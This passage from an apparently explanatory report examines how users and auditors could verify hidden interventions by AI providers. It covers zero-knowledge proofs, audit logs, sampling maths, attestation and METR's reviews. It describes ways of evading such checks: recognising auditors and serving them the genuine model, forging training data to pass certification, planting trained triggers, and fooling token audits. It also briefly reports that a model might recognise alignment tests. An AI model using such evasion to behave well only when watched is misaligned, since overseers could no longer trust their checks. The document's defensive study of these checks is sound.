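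Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof of the 32-billion-parameter model at 6.4 cents. Scaled down to the 1-billion-parameter classifier and 1,000 tokens, that is about a twentieth of a cent. A service that answered a billion requests a day and flagged 0.03% of them would pay roughly $150 a day to prove every flag. Proving the result for all the unflagged requests too would bring the bill to nearly half a million dollars a day. Sable's price doesn't include zero knowledge, so the true figures would probably be somewhat higher.

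So the computation required is no longer a good reason to refuse to provide proofs for flagged messages. The provider would have to convert the classifier to whole numbers and use that version for its real decisions. Otherwise, a score near the threshold could be above it in the live system but below it in the proof, or vice versa. The provider should also measure the converted version's error rate, since Solberg's results show that converted models don't always agree with the originals.

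The estimate doesn't apply to detectors that read the large model's internal states instead of the user's text. Such a detector may be a single short calculation that takes almost no computing power to prove, but the provider would first have to prove that the internal states are genuine, which requires proving part of the large model's computation as well.

### Passing a test the provider has already seen

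Proving a score doesn't show whether the classifier is any good. The provider could also prove in zero knowledge that the classifier behind *K* correctly labels, say, 99% of the test messages an auditor supplies.

Luck and colleagues studied schemes of this kind and found that the cryptography worked as intended, but most had a gap in their assumptions. The proofs showed that the committed model did well on the auditor's data, and readers would naturally assume it would do well on new data too. That doesn't follow if the provider saw the test before committing to the model. Many audits use public datasets, and companies often show their test data to the supplier without first making it commit to a model.

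In the experiments, a dishonest provider exploited this by forging its training data and then training the model honestly on it, so a proof of correct training would also have passed. The model mentioned earlier, which passed its audit but failed on fresh data, came from such an attack. Luck and colleagues ran similar attacks on certificates of fairness and differential privacy, a limit on how much a model reveals about any one person in its training data. Standard statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data didn't detect the forgeries.

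They then examined nine published certification schemes. Three were vulnerable. Another three appeared to be, because their descriptions suggest testing on public data but omit the details needed to confirm this. The other three resisted the attack, and two of those keep auditing while the model is in use.

The main fix is for the provider to commit to its model before the auditor draws test data, which must be independent of both the model and its training data. Luck and colleagues prove that a model that passes a test run in this order will also have the certified property in use, up to a small, calculable error. They also warn against reusing a test once the provider has learned much of it.

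In the song case, the auditor would wait for *K* and then collect new lyrics and new poems. The auditor needs a new set every time because the provider has to read the messages to produce a zero-knowledge proof. This is a disadvantage compared with secure hardware, which can keep the test messages secret from the provider.

Testing on fresh data also can't reliably reveal rare behaviour. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in 10,000, such as those that mention a particular competitor, a test with 2,000 new messages has an 82% chance of containing none of them. The provider would have a valid proof of a low error rate, but that rate would not hold for users who write about that competitor.

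## Can audit logs and spot checks catch false disclosures?

If proving every reply is impractical, a provider can record all of them and let an auditor check a few later. In the song case, the auditor would compare the receipt of 10 March with the text the model read that day. The provider has to finalize the record before it learns which replies the auditor will check, and the auditor has to check enough of the relevant ones.

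### What the log contains

An audit log has one entry per reply. The entry holds the receipt, along with the secrets that the receipt only commits to:

- the full text that the model read, with its salt
- the classifier's version, score and threshold
- the action, and the program or employee that ordered it
- the hash of the previous entry

The last item chains the entries together, much as AEX links the pieces of an answer. The hash of entry *i* is *h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁), where *e*ᵢ is the rest of the entry. The provider could still edit an entry and recompute the hashes from that entry on, so it also has to send the newest hash to outside witnesses, say every hour.

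Chaining doesn't help if an event was never logged. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a flag meant for internal use turned off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging. Anthropic could reconstruct what had happened only from the raw transcripts. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. A log of hidden interventions should run in a separate program that the intervention software can't switch off.

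### Readers, retention and privacy

Users should be able to read their own log entries, except for the secret text. An auditor needs the complete entries in its sample, and a court may need those involved in a dispute. The provider's staff should have little access, and the software should record each time they open an entry.

An auditor who reads the model's input also reads the user's message, which may be about an illness or a divorce. Keeping these messages longer makes a leak more damaging, but an auditor can't check them once they are deleted. Under a 30-day retention policy like the one Anthropic introduced with Fable, an auditor who came once a quarter would find two thirds of the conversations deleted. The auditor could instead sample conversations every day, and the provider would keep only the sampled ones for longer.

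When an entry expires, the provider can delete the text and the salt but keep the hash, so the chain stays intact.

Some business customers have agreements that the provider will keep none of their data. For them, the provider could encrypt each log entry with an auditor's public key and give the encrypted entry to the customer. The customer couldn't read the reminder, the provider would keep no copy, and the auditor could decrypt the entry if the customer complained. But anyone who stole the auditor's private key and a customer's entries could read every reminder in them.

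### Logging duties in law

No law in force in the EU or the US states appears to require such a log for an ordinary chatbot. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to record events automatically, and Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months. Under this year's amendment, these duties begin on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. They might then cover a hidden instruction in a hiring tool, if the instruction affects the risks the logs are meant to reveal. The Act's rules for general-purpose models require technical documentation and, for the most powerful models, reports of serious incidents.

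California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither requires developers to keep records of individual conversations. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, and an auditor might ask about hidden safeguards if the developer's framework mentions them.

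### Commit first, open on demand

Like FlashProve-Next, the method in *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) makes the provider commit to the whole calculation behind a reply before it learns which parts it must prove. For a small model, proving seven of the calculation's 47 chunks took 22% as long as proving them all.

CommitLLM uses the same order but does not produce a proof for each response. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems in Buenos Aires developed it with the company LambdaClass and announced it in April 2026. The provider commits to the model's weights and settings, runs the model on its normal GPUs, and returns a short receipt with each answer. If the user challenges an answer, the provider reveals parts of the recorded calculation, and the user's computer checks them against the weights.

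Recording the calculation added 12% to 14% to the provider's work. A routine check of Llama 70B took 1.3 milliseconds per token on an ordinary processor, or about a quarter of a second for a 200-token reply. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller overhead for an older Llama model, at 0.97% for the provider and 0.12% for the checker.

Both methods require a published model, so neither works for Claude or ChatGPT. They suit a user who rents an open model from a hosting company and suspects that the company adds its own instructions. If the user knows the whole input, a sentence added by the company should show up as a mismatch. Neither method can check a reminder that must stay secret, because the checker needs the input to follow the calculation.

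Guo and colleagues designed IMMACULATE for models with secret weights. It needs an auditor who poses as an ordinary user:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to a full-precision version of its model.
2. While the live model answers, software stores about 1 kilobyte per token or less, and returns a commitment to this record with the reply.
3. The auditor receives the reply and only then reveals who it is.
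4. The provider reruns the request on the committed model and proves how far the live model's probabilities were from the committed model's.

Rounding changes the probabilities much less than swapping in a smaller model does. When the server ran the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 as claimed, the two sets of probabilities differed by more than a tenth at 0.017% of the tokens. When the researchers substituted the 8-billion-parameter version, that share rose to 11%.

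The test flagged 42% to 99% of the replies from substituted models, depending on the model and the questions, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those from copies that ran at lower precision. Guo and colleagues estimate that it wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 100,000 honest replies. Keeping the records slowed the service by at most 1%. Producing a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as producing the original answer, which is practical if the auditor asks for a few thousand proofs a day. The prototype ran these proofs in a processor's TEE, so the measured times depend on trusted hardware, even though the method doesn't require it.

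The design assumes a provider that cheats on at least 10% of requests. With 3,000 audits a day and an alarm at four flagged replies, the auditor has at least a 30% chance of catching such a provider on any given day. The provider's chance of going 30 days without being caught is then about 1 in 44,000.

Rarer cheating is much harder to catch. Suppose the provider secretly uses a weaker model for 0.03% of requests, the rate Anthropic forecast for Fable's hidden safeguard, and the test flags 40% of those replies. The auditor then needs about 25,000 audits for a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the test flags only 1.3% of them, the auditor needs about 770,000. That many audits might produce seven or eight false alarms and about three real detections.

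Guo and colleagues consider providers that cheat to save money, and they exclude cheats that add computing work, as a reminder does. The committed model would give different probabilities without the reminder's 40 words, so their test should still react to an undeclared reminder, but they didn't measure how strongly.

### How many receipts to open

The sampling formula for FlashProve-Next also works for receipts. If a fraction *p* of them is false, and an auditor opens *n* at random and recognises every false one, the chance of finding at least one is

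1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Share of receipts that are false | Openings for a 95% chance | Openings for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.03% | 9,985 | 15,349 |
| 0.001% | About 300,000 | About 460,000 |

For a 95% chance, the number of openings needed is close to 3 divided by *p*. It hardly depends on the size of the service, so a billion receipts need about as many openings as a million. At a minute each, 9,985 openings would take one person about four weeks, though software could do most of the comparing.

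This strongly assumes that the auditor can recognise a false receipt. If the provider wrote the same lie in the receipt and the log, the two will match when the auditor opens the commitments. To detect the lie, the auditor needs evidence from the run, such as an attestation, a proof, or a rerun of the model on the logged input. If that evidence exposes only half of the false receipts, the auditor has to open about twice as many receipts to have the same chance of catching a false one.

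To keep the selection unpredictable, the auditor should draw it only after the witnesses have received that day's final hash.

Spot checks by customers work much worse than checks by an auditor because customers can open only their own receipts. Suppose a service has 100,000 business customers of equal size, 0.03% of its receipts are false, and all the false ones go to 100 customers. Then 30% of the receipts those 100 customers get are false. An auditor who opened 10,000 receipts spread over the whole service would have a 95% chance of finding a false one. If 100 randomly chosen customers each opened 100 of their own receipts, their chance would be only about 10%, because at least one of them would have to be a target. The provider can reduce that chance to zero by never deceiving customers it knows will check.

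An auditor can do much better by guessing who the targets are. If it suspects interference with AI research, it can sample only from organisations that train models. If there are 1,000 of these and they include all 100 targets, 3% of their receipts are false, and opening 99 of them gives a 95% chance of finding a false one. But if the provider was deceiving journalists, the auditor would find nothing. It should therefore keep part of its sample random and use complaints to direct the rest.

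### Tests that need no cooperation

Outsiders can also check a service's answers for signs of hidden changes. *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prompt Detective, a statistical test for people who suspect a service has copied their system prompt. The tester collects answers from the service and from a model running the known prompt, then calculates whether the two groups differ by more than chance would explain. Even minor changes to a prompt produced measurably different answers.

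This would help someone with a leaked copy of the song reminder check whether the provider still used it, but it wouldn't work without a text to test.

A user without the text can compare two accounts instead. Suppose a research group suspects its account is treated worse, and a hidden reminder raises the share of refusals from 20% to 30%. By the standard formula, the group needs about 290 answers from each account for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the reminder turned nearly every translation into a summary, a few answers would be enough. The group still wouldn't know whether a reminder, a fallback or a trial of a new model version had caused the difference.

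In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested ways to detect a substituted model. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers that identified, with about 98% accuracy, which of several different models wrote a text. Cai and colleagues trained similar classifiers to distinguish a model from a compressed copy, using 10,000 answers from each version. These classifiers were 48% to 52% accurate, no better than chance.

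A statistical comparison of whole sets of answers did better on large models, but only when the provider substituted the copy often. When the provider used the copy for 20% of requests, the test flagged it about as often as it would flag an honest provider. A fallback that affects 0.03% of requests is far too rare for such a test to detect.

Asking the models about themselves was also unreliable. They gave correct technical details less than 5% of the time, and a system prompt could make a model claim to be a different one.

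The probabilities a model assigns to each token are much better evidence, but the tester needs a trusted copy of the model to compare them with. Only the provider has such a copy if the model is secret. The provider can also stop returning the probabilities. Anthropic's API didn't offer them when Cai and colleagues surveyed providers in March 2025.

### Auditors who see the secret

The provider can instead show the hidden text to an auditor who publishes only a verdict. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, worked this way when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports in 2026. Those reports concern catastrophic risks, not hidden prompts, but in both cases the public must judge a conclusion without seeing the evidence.

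An auditor who depends on a company for access can still criticise it in public. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. But it also wrote that several supporting claims were weak, and that the alignment tests might have missed problems because the model could recognise a test.

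In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more private information. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), this included training metrics, the test scores of unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR could publish its main finding, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

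The agreement let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check whether the missing evidence supports the conclusion.

METR's access was most useful where it could compare a public statement with a private one. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version included a central estimate just below two and a note that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was defensible, but it gave the wrong impression to readers, who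 had no way to notice. In the same way, an auditor could expose a hidden reminder whose "copyright" label was technically correct but whose text mostly promoted a partner's music service.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, warns against relying too much on such verdicts. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra points out that AI companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify or refute. A receipt is such a claim, because the model's input either contained the registered text or didn't. Two competent auditors with the same evidence should agree on that, but whether the text deserves its label is a matter of judgement. An auditor should report the two results separately and, for the second, publish its criteria and the number of doubtful cases.

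Hidden texts can also leak from any auditor who sees them. In March, attackers stole a key from METR that gave access to public models, and in May others tried and failed to reach its internal data through a part of its network that it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its staff refer to unreleased models by codenames. An auditor of hidden prompts could reduce the risk further by reading them on the provider's premises and taking away only the hashes.

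### Recognising the auditor

A provider that recognises an audit can behave well until the audit ends. Cai and colleagues describe a service that compares incoming prompts with known test questions, then sends matches to the genuine model and all other prompts to a cheaper one. Similarly, investigators found in 2015 that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced emissions only when it detected a laboratory test.

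IMMACULATE works only if the provider can't tell the auditor from other users, which is hard to arrange. A new account that sends 3,000 test questions a day is easy to spot. The auditor could pay existing customers to pass on its questions, but the auditor would also have to imitate the kind of customer the provider wants to deceive.

Auditing past conversations is safer than running separate tests, where the provider can give the checker a clean answer. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) proposes such audits for detecting model substitution. With each answer, the provider returns a commitment to a record of which internal patterns were active in the model at each token. The checker then picks random tokens from that conversation and compares their patterns with those expected from the advertised model. An audit log has the same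 advantage over separate tests for detecting hidden prompts, because the auditor can choose among real users' replies long after the provider sent them.

### Missing entries and friendly auditors

The provider could also keep conversations it lied about out of the log. To make this riskier, each receipt should state the position of its log entry, so that the user's software can check that the entry exists. An auditor can also compare the number of entries with records that the provider keeps for other reasons. If the provider billed customers for 1,000,000 replies but logged only 999,700, it has to explain the missing 300. Billing records work for this only with paid requests, because free users aren't billed.

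A provider that expects a bad result can choose an auditor who is unlikely to publish one. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (2026) wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, and announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. But a financially independent auditor may still need the company's permission to see anything.

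In early 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that each company could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR's need for good relations with the companies also made it slower to contest redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

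The companies' control over publication has varied between reviews. The four companies had no right to approve that joint report. In September, Anthropic could edit the text of METR's summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR (2026)). In October, Anthropic could have vetoed a review of its August risk report, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

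For hidden interventions, a regulator could assign the auditor, replace it every few years, and pay it from a fee on all providers. If the regulator announced each audit when it began, a provider couldn't drop out unnoticed. The auditor could also publish a commitment to its draft report before the provider reads it. If the final report then looked suspiciously mild, a court could order the auditor to open the commitment and show what had changed.

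A legislature can also demand the evidence. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version of METR's November report. Lawmakers could then ask an expert Anthropic didn't choose whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusion.

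## Can a provider prove that nothing else was changed?

A provider can prove that it added a registered text without proving that it added nothing else. In the song case, the provider may have followed the 40-word copyright reminder with an unregistered sentence recommending a partner's music service. The receipt would still be accurate about the reminder.

Completeness means that the provider discloses every intervention, so if it discloses none, none took place. Let *x* be everything the model read, *s* the system prompt, *m* the user's message and *r* the reminder. Completeness requires a stronger statement than "*x* contains *r*", which would be true even if *x* included other text. The provider must prove that "*x* consists of *s*, *m* and *r*, in that order", which rules out any other text.

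A reply depends on more than the prompt. The provider also has to account for the model's weights, the calculation, the random choice of each token, and anything that happens to the reply before the user gets it.

### Receipts that report no intervention

If a provider sends receipts only for altered replies, a user who gets no receipt can't tell whether the provider left the conversation alone or hid a change. Every reply therefore needs a receipt, with "none" in the action field if the provider changed nothing. The user's software should treat a missing receipt as a failure. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) proposes the same rule for AI agents that change computer systems, so that an action without a complete record counts as unauthorised.

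"None" also has to cover every kind of change. The receipt of 10 March had fields for added text and the model's name, but none for steering vectors or sampling settings, so a provider could have steered the model and still filled in every field truthfully. A better receipt would list each kind of change with its own value. Guan's AEX does something similar on a small scale. Its hash of a request can record that certain fields were absent, which stops other software from filling them in unnoticed.

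Someone chatting with a model would notice a missing receipt immediately, but a company whose coding agents make thousands of requests overnight might not. If the provider numbers each customer's receipts in order, a jump from 2 to 4 shows that one is missing. Checking receipts one at a time can't reveal a missing one. *Notarized Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that returns ten receipts when twenty exist, and those ten pass every cryptographic check.

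A single counter for the whole service would reveal how much other customers use it. A customer who received number 1,000 at noon and number 51,000 an hour later would learn that other customers had sent about 50,000 requests. Song rejects such counters for this reason and links the turns of each conversation instead. Each turn's record includes its number and a hash based on the previous record. The user's software has to keep the latest record, or the provider could return to an earlier turn and continue from there.

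Unbroken numbering shows that no receipt is missing, but the receipts can still be false. Logs for AI agents have the same problem. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) protects events that reach its log but explicitly doesn't guarantee that every event gets there. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which a log kept by an agent's own software contained 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

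An outside log works for agents because their actions often reach someone else, such as a bank or a website. A hidden prompt reaches only the provider's model, so the user needs attested hardware or a proof of the calculation instead.

### Where a change could hide

The table shows whether each method would expose an undisclosed change, and on what condition.

| Undisclosed change | Receipt alone | Attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
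|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted prompt text | Only if an auditor obtains the real input | Yes, if the attested program assembles the whole input | Yes, if the proof covers the whole input |
| Routing to another model | Only if logs or tests contradict the model's name | Yes, if the program checks the hash of the model it runs | Yes, because nearly all of the calculation would be wrong |
| Steering vector | No | Yes, if the attestation covers everything that runs the model | Yes with a full proof; a sampled proof can miss a vector at one layer |
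| PEFT | No | Yes, if the program hashes all weights and can't load more later | Yes with a full proof; with a sampled proof, only if enough layers change |
| Altered sampling | No | Yes, if the record includes the settings and the user supplies the random seed | Yes on the same condition; a sampled proof can miss a few tokens |
| Filter on the output | No | Yes, if the program runs every filter and signs the final reply | Yes, if the proof ties the whole generated text to the whole reply |
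| Behaviour trained into the weights | No | No | No |

The condition for prompt text is hard to meet when a chatbot reads search results or help pages, because the provider can't register those texts in advance. A rule such as "insert the relevant help page" would have allowed WhatsApp's hidden notes, and a proof that the software followed the rule would still have been valid. The provider could give the user the address and hash of each page, so the user's software could fetch the page and check it against the hash. That would work for public pages but not for internal documents.

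Whether a sampled proof catches a steering vector or extra weights depends on how many layers they affect. FlashProve-Next counts a piece of the calculation as spoiled if it is wrong or if certain earlier pieces that feed it are wrong. When Song made a small model skip every second layer, only 23% of the calculation was wrong directly, but this rule raised the spoiled share to 97%. Extra weights in every second layer should therefore push the spoiled share above the default 50% threshold, provided their effect is larger than the rounding margin. A change at one layer would leave the share far below that threshold.

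Altering how tokens are sampled can make an even smaller change to a reply. Suppose a provider sets the probability of a rival's name to zero, and this changes one token in a 200-token reply. A check of 105 random tokens would miss the change about 59% of the time.

### A committed rule that discriminates

Suppose a provider registers this policy under the label "frontier model development":

> If the user works for a rival AI company, leave out the most useful part of the answer.

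The provider then applies the rule exactly as written and discloses each use. The receipts are correct, the text is on the public list, and every attestation and proof passes. These methods check whether the provider followed its rule, so they don't detect a problem with the rule itself.

The closest public example is Fable 5's frontier-development safeguard. In the revised system card, Anthropic (2026) said it was worried about speeding up developers who might lack comparable safeguards. But Anthropic describes the classifier publicly, and it detects the topic of a request rather than the user's employer, so a rival's lawyer asking about contracts shouldn't trigger it. A secret rule with the same label could target that lawyer too.

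The simplest protection is to limit the information the secret rule receives. If the wrapper's public code passes only the message to the rule, users can confirm without reading the rule that it never receives their email address, employer or payment history. A message can still reveal where someone works, for instance through a company name in a piece of code. The provider would also need an exception for customers it has vetted, such as biologists with access to looser safeguards.

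An auditor who opens the commitment would spot the sentence about rivals in seconds. Nobody can read a classifier with a billion weights that way, so the auditor would have to test it, for example by taking 1,000 real requests, changing only the company's name in each, and running both versions through the committed classifier. If 20 of the pairs get different results, the name caused those differences. This test works only if the auditor thinks of the right detail to change. Swapping company names wouldn't reveal, for instance, that a classifier reacts to a programming library that only one rival uses.

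Paired requests can also expose changes in a live service that doesn't cooperate. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied providers that secretly make a model write longer answers so they can charge for more tokens. They tested five methods, including hidden system prompts, extra text around the question and fine-tuned weights. Each made answers more than ten times longer on average, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

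Their test sends each of 20 questions twice, once as it is and once with a request for a longer answer. An honest service gives a much longer answer the second time. A service that has already stretched its answers has little room to add more, so its second answer is hardly longer. The test detected 85.1% of the manipulated services on average, with false alarms below 2%, and it flagged 7 of 15 real services. Nobody outside those seven knows what they did, so the flags justify suspicion but don't prove manipulation.

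The tester doesn't need access to the prompt or the weights, so the test can catch a change wherever the provider hides it. But the tester has to know what effect to look for. A user could easily measure answer length, for example, but would struggle to measure whether the provider had left out "the most useful part".

### Moving the intervention into training

The provider can also stop adding the song reminder and train the model to summarise lyrics instead of translating them. It could even merge a set of PEFT weights into the model. The merged model would get a new version number, and a receipt with "none" in every field would be accurate. Song says FlashProve-Next cannot detect models with hidden trained behaviour, since the proof only confirms that the committed weights produced the reply.

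Strict disclosure rules could push providers in this direction. Providers would still need reminders for urgent fixes, because retraining is slower than editing a reminder.

Training can also create behaviour that appears only after a trigger. In one of their five methods, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models to write very long answers when the input contained a particular phrase and to behave normally otherwise. The provider in that experiment added the phrase secretly, so a proof covering the whole input would expose it. But the provider wouldn't have to add anything if the trigger were something users type themselves, such as the name of a rival's product.

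Commitments still help a little. If every receipt contains a hash of the weights, customers can compare hashes to find out whether one of them is getting a different model. The provider would then have to put any targeted behaviour into the model everyone uses, where outsiders can look for it.

An auditor could also run the same requests on the old and new versions. If the old model translated 90% of song lyrics and the new one translates 10%, a few dozen requests would make the change obvious. This test would miss a behaviour with a trigger unless the auditor included the trigger in the requests. It is feasible to do this for likely targets, since testing 500 names of companies, journalists and products with 20 requests each would take 10,000 runs.

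Reviewing the training material would help the auditor choose what to test. The instructions for human raters are short enough to read, and software can search the training examples for names. But the material is vast. Anthropic says it trained Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on web pages, private datasets and text generated by other models. A preference for one company could enter through any of these sources even if nobody wrote a rule favoring that company.

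### Leaks through time, token counts and bills

Even if the proof hides the text a provider added, the bill may reveal that something was added. The song reminder is about 55 tokens long. If the API reports and charges for everything the model read, a developer can send lyrics and an ordinary text of the same length, and see that the request with lyrics was billed for about 55 more tokens.

The number of extra tokens can even help identify the reminder. If the registry holds 1,024 texts whose lengths are spread evenly between 20 and 200 tokens, a count of exactly 55 extra tokens leaves about six candidates.

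The provider could leave hidden text out of the token count and pay for it itself. At $10 per million tokens, adding 55 hidden tokens to each of 300,000 replies a day would cost about $165 a day. The drawback is that an accurate count also helps honest users, who can question a receipt that reports no added text when the count is 55 tokens too high.

Response times also leak information. If a fallback model takes seven seconds and the usual model takes four, a user who times the replies can often tell which one answered. The provider could hide this by delaying every reply to seven seconds, but then almost every user would wait three extra seconds because of a change that affects 0.03% of requests. Rounding response times up to the next full second would add only half a second on average, but it would hide only small differences.

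Proofs can leak information in the same ways, so Song pads every proof to 8 MiB and holds it until a fixed time. At a billion replies a day, sending a proof with each would take about 8.4 petabytes of data daily. In Song's tests on a small model, making a proof took about 103 times as long as writing the reply. He therefore suggests proving at most 1% of replies, which would roughly double the computing needed.

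The proof also has to hide the conversation's exact length. Song estimated that in a simple design, a proof for 32,768 tokens would be about 30 times as large as one for 1,024, so padding every short conversation to the maximum would be wasteful. Song therefore rounds the length up to the next power of two, which at most doubles it.

### Checking hidden tokens

Researchers have studied how to check token counts because customers already pay for text they can't see. Reasoning models write long notes before they answer, and the provider often returns only the answer and the number of tokens. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) shows an API response that reports 2,624 reasoning tokens, a count the customer had to trust.

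Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, proposed a way for an outside auditor to check such a number without reading the notes:

1. The provider divides the notes into blocks of, say, 256 tokens. It turns each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, using a model the auditor chose.
2. It puts hashes of the embeddings into a Merkle tree and gives the auditor the root.
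3. The auditor picks tokens at random, and the provider reveals their embeddings and the hashes that lead to the root.
4. Two small neural networks judge whether the tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the answer.

CoIn detected up to 94.7% of cases in which the provider had added three times as many fake tokens as there were real ones. With 10% fake tokens, the rate was 40.1%. The method needs the provider's cooperation and an auditor both sides trust. A false alarm can force an honest provider to reveal its notes. A language model could also use the embeddings to reconstruct the gist of a block, though not its wording. For a 40-word reminder, the gist would reveal most of what the provider wants to keep secret.

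Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, later found that a dishonest provider could pass CoIn's audit while charging for many times the real number of tokens. The auditor sees only evidence that the provider prepared, which can include plausible text that the model didn't write while answering. The researchers recommend attestation, proofs of the calculation or a rerun by a third party. Attested hardware that only counts tokens wouldn't be enough for hidden text, because the provider could give it padding to count.

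CoIn searches for tokens the provider charged for but the model never wrote. The lie in the song case is the opposite, because the model read the tokens of an undisclosed reminder but the provider never listed them. The provider could leave those tokens out of the tree, and all checks on the remaining tokens would pass.

### What the user with the song lyrics knows

Suppose the provider gives this user the strongest evidence available in principle, a numbered receipt with a full proof of the input, the classifier, the model's calculation and the reply. The user then knows that:

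- the model read the committed system prompt, the lyrics and the registered reminder, and nothing else
- the committed classifier scored the lyrics above its threshold
- the named version of the model wrote the reply, without a steering vector or extra weights
- the reply arrived uncut.

Several things could still have happened unseen:

- The reminder or the system prompt might promote a partner's music service, if no auditor has read them.
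- The classifier might flag songs from one record label more readily than others.
- The provider might have trained the model to steer people away from translations and towards paid services.

If the user has only an ordinary signed receipt, any of the seven changes in the table could also have taken place.
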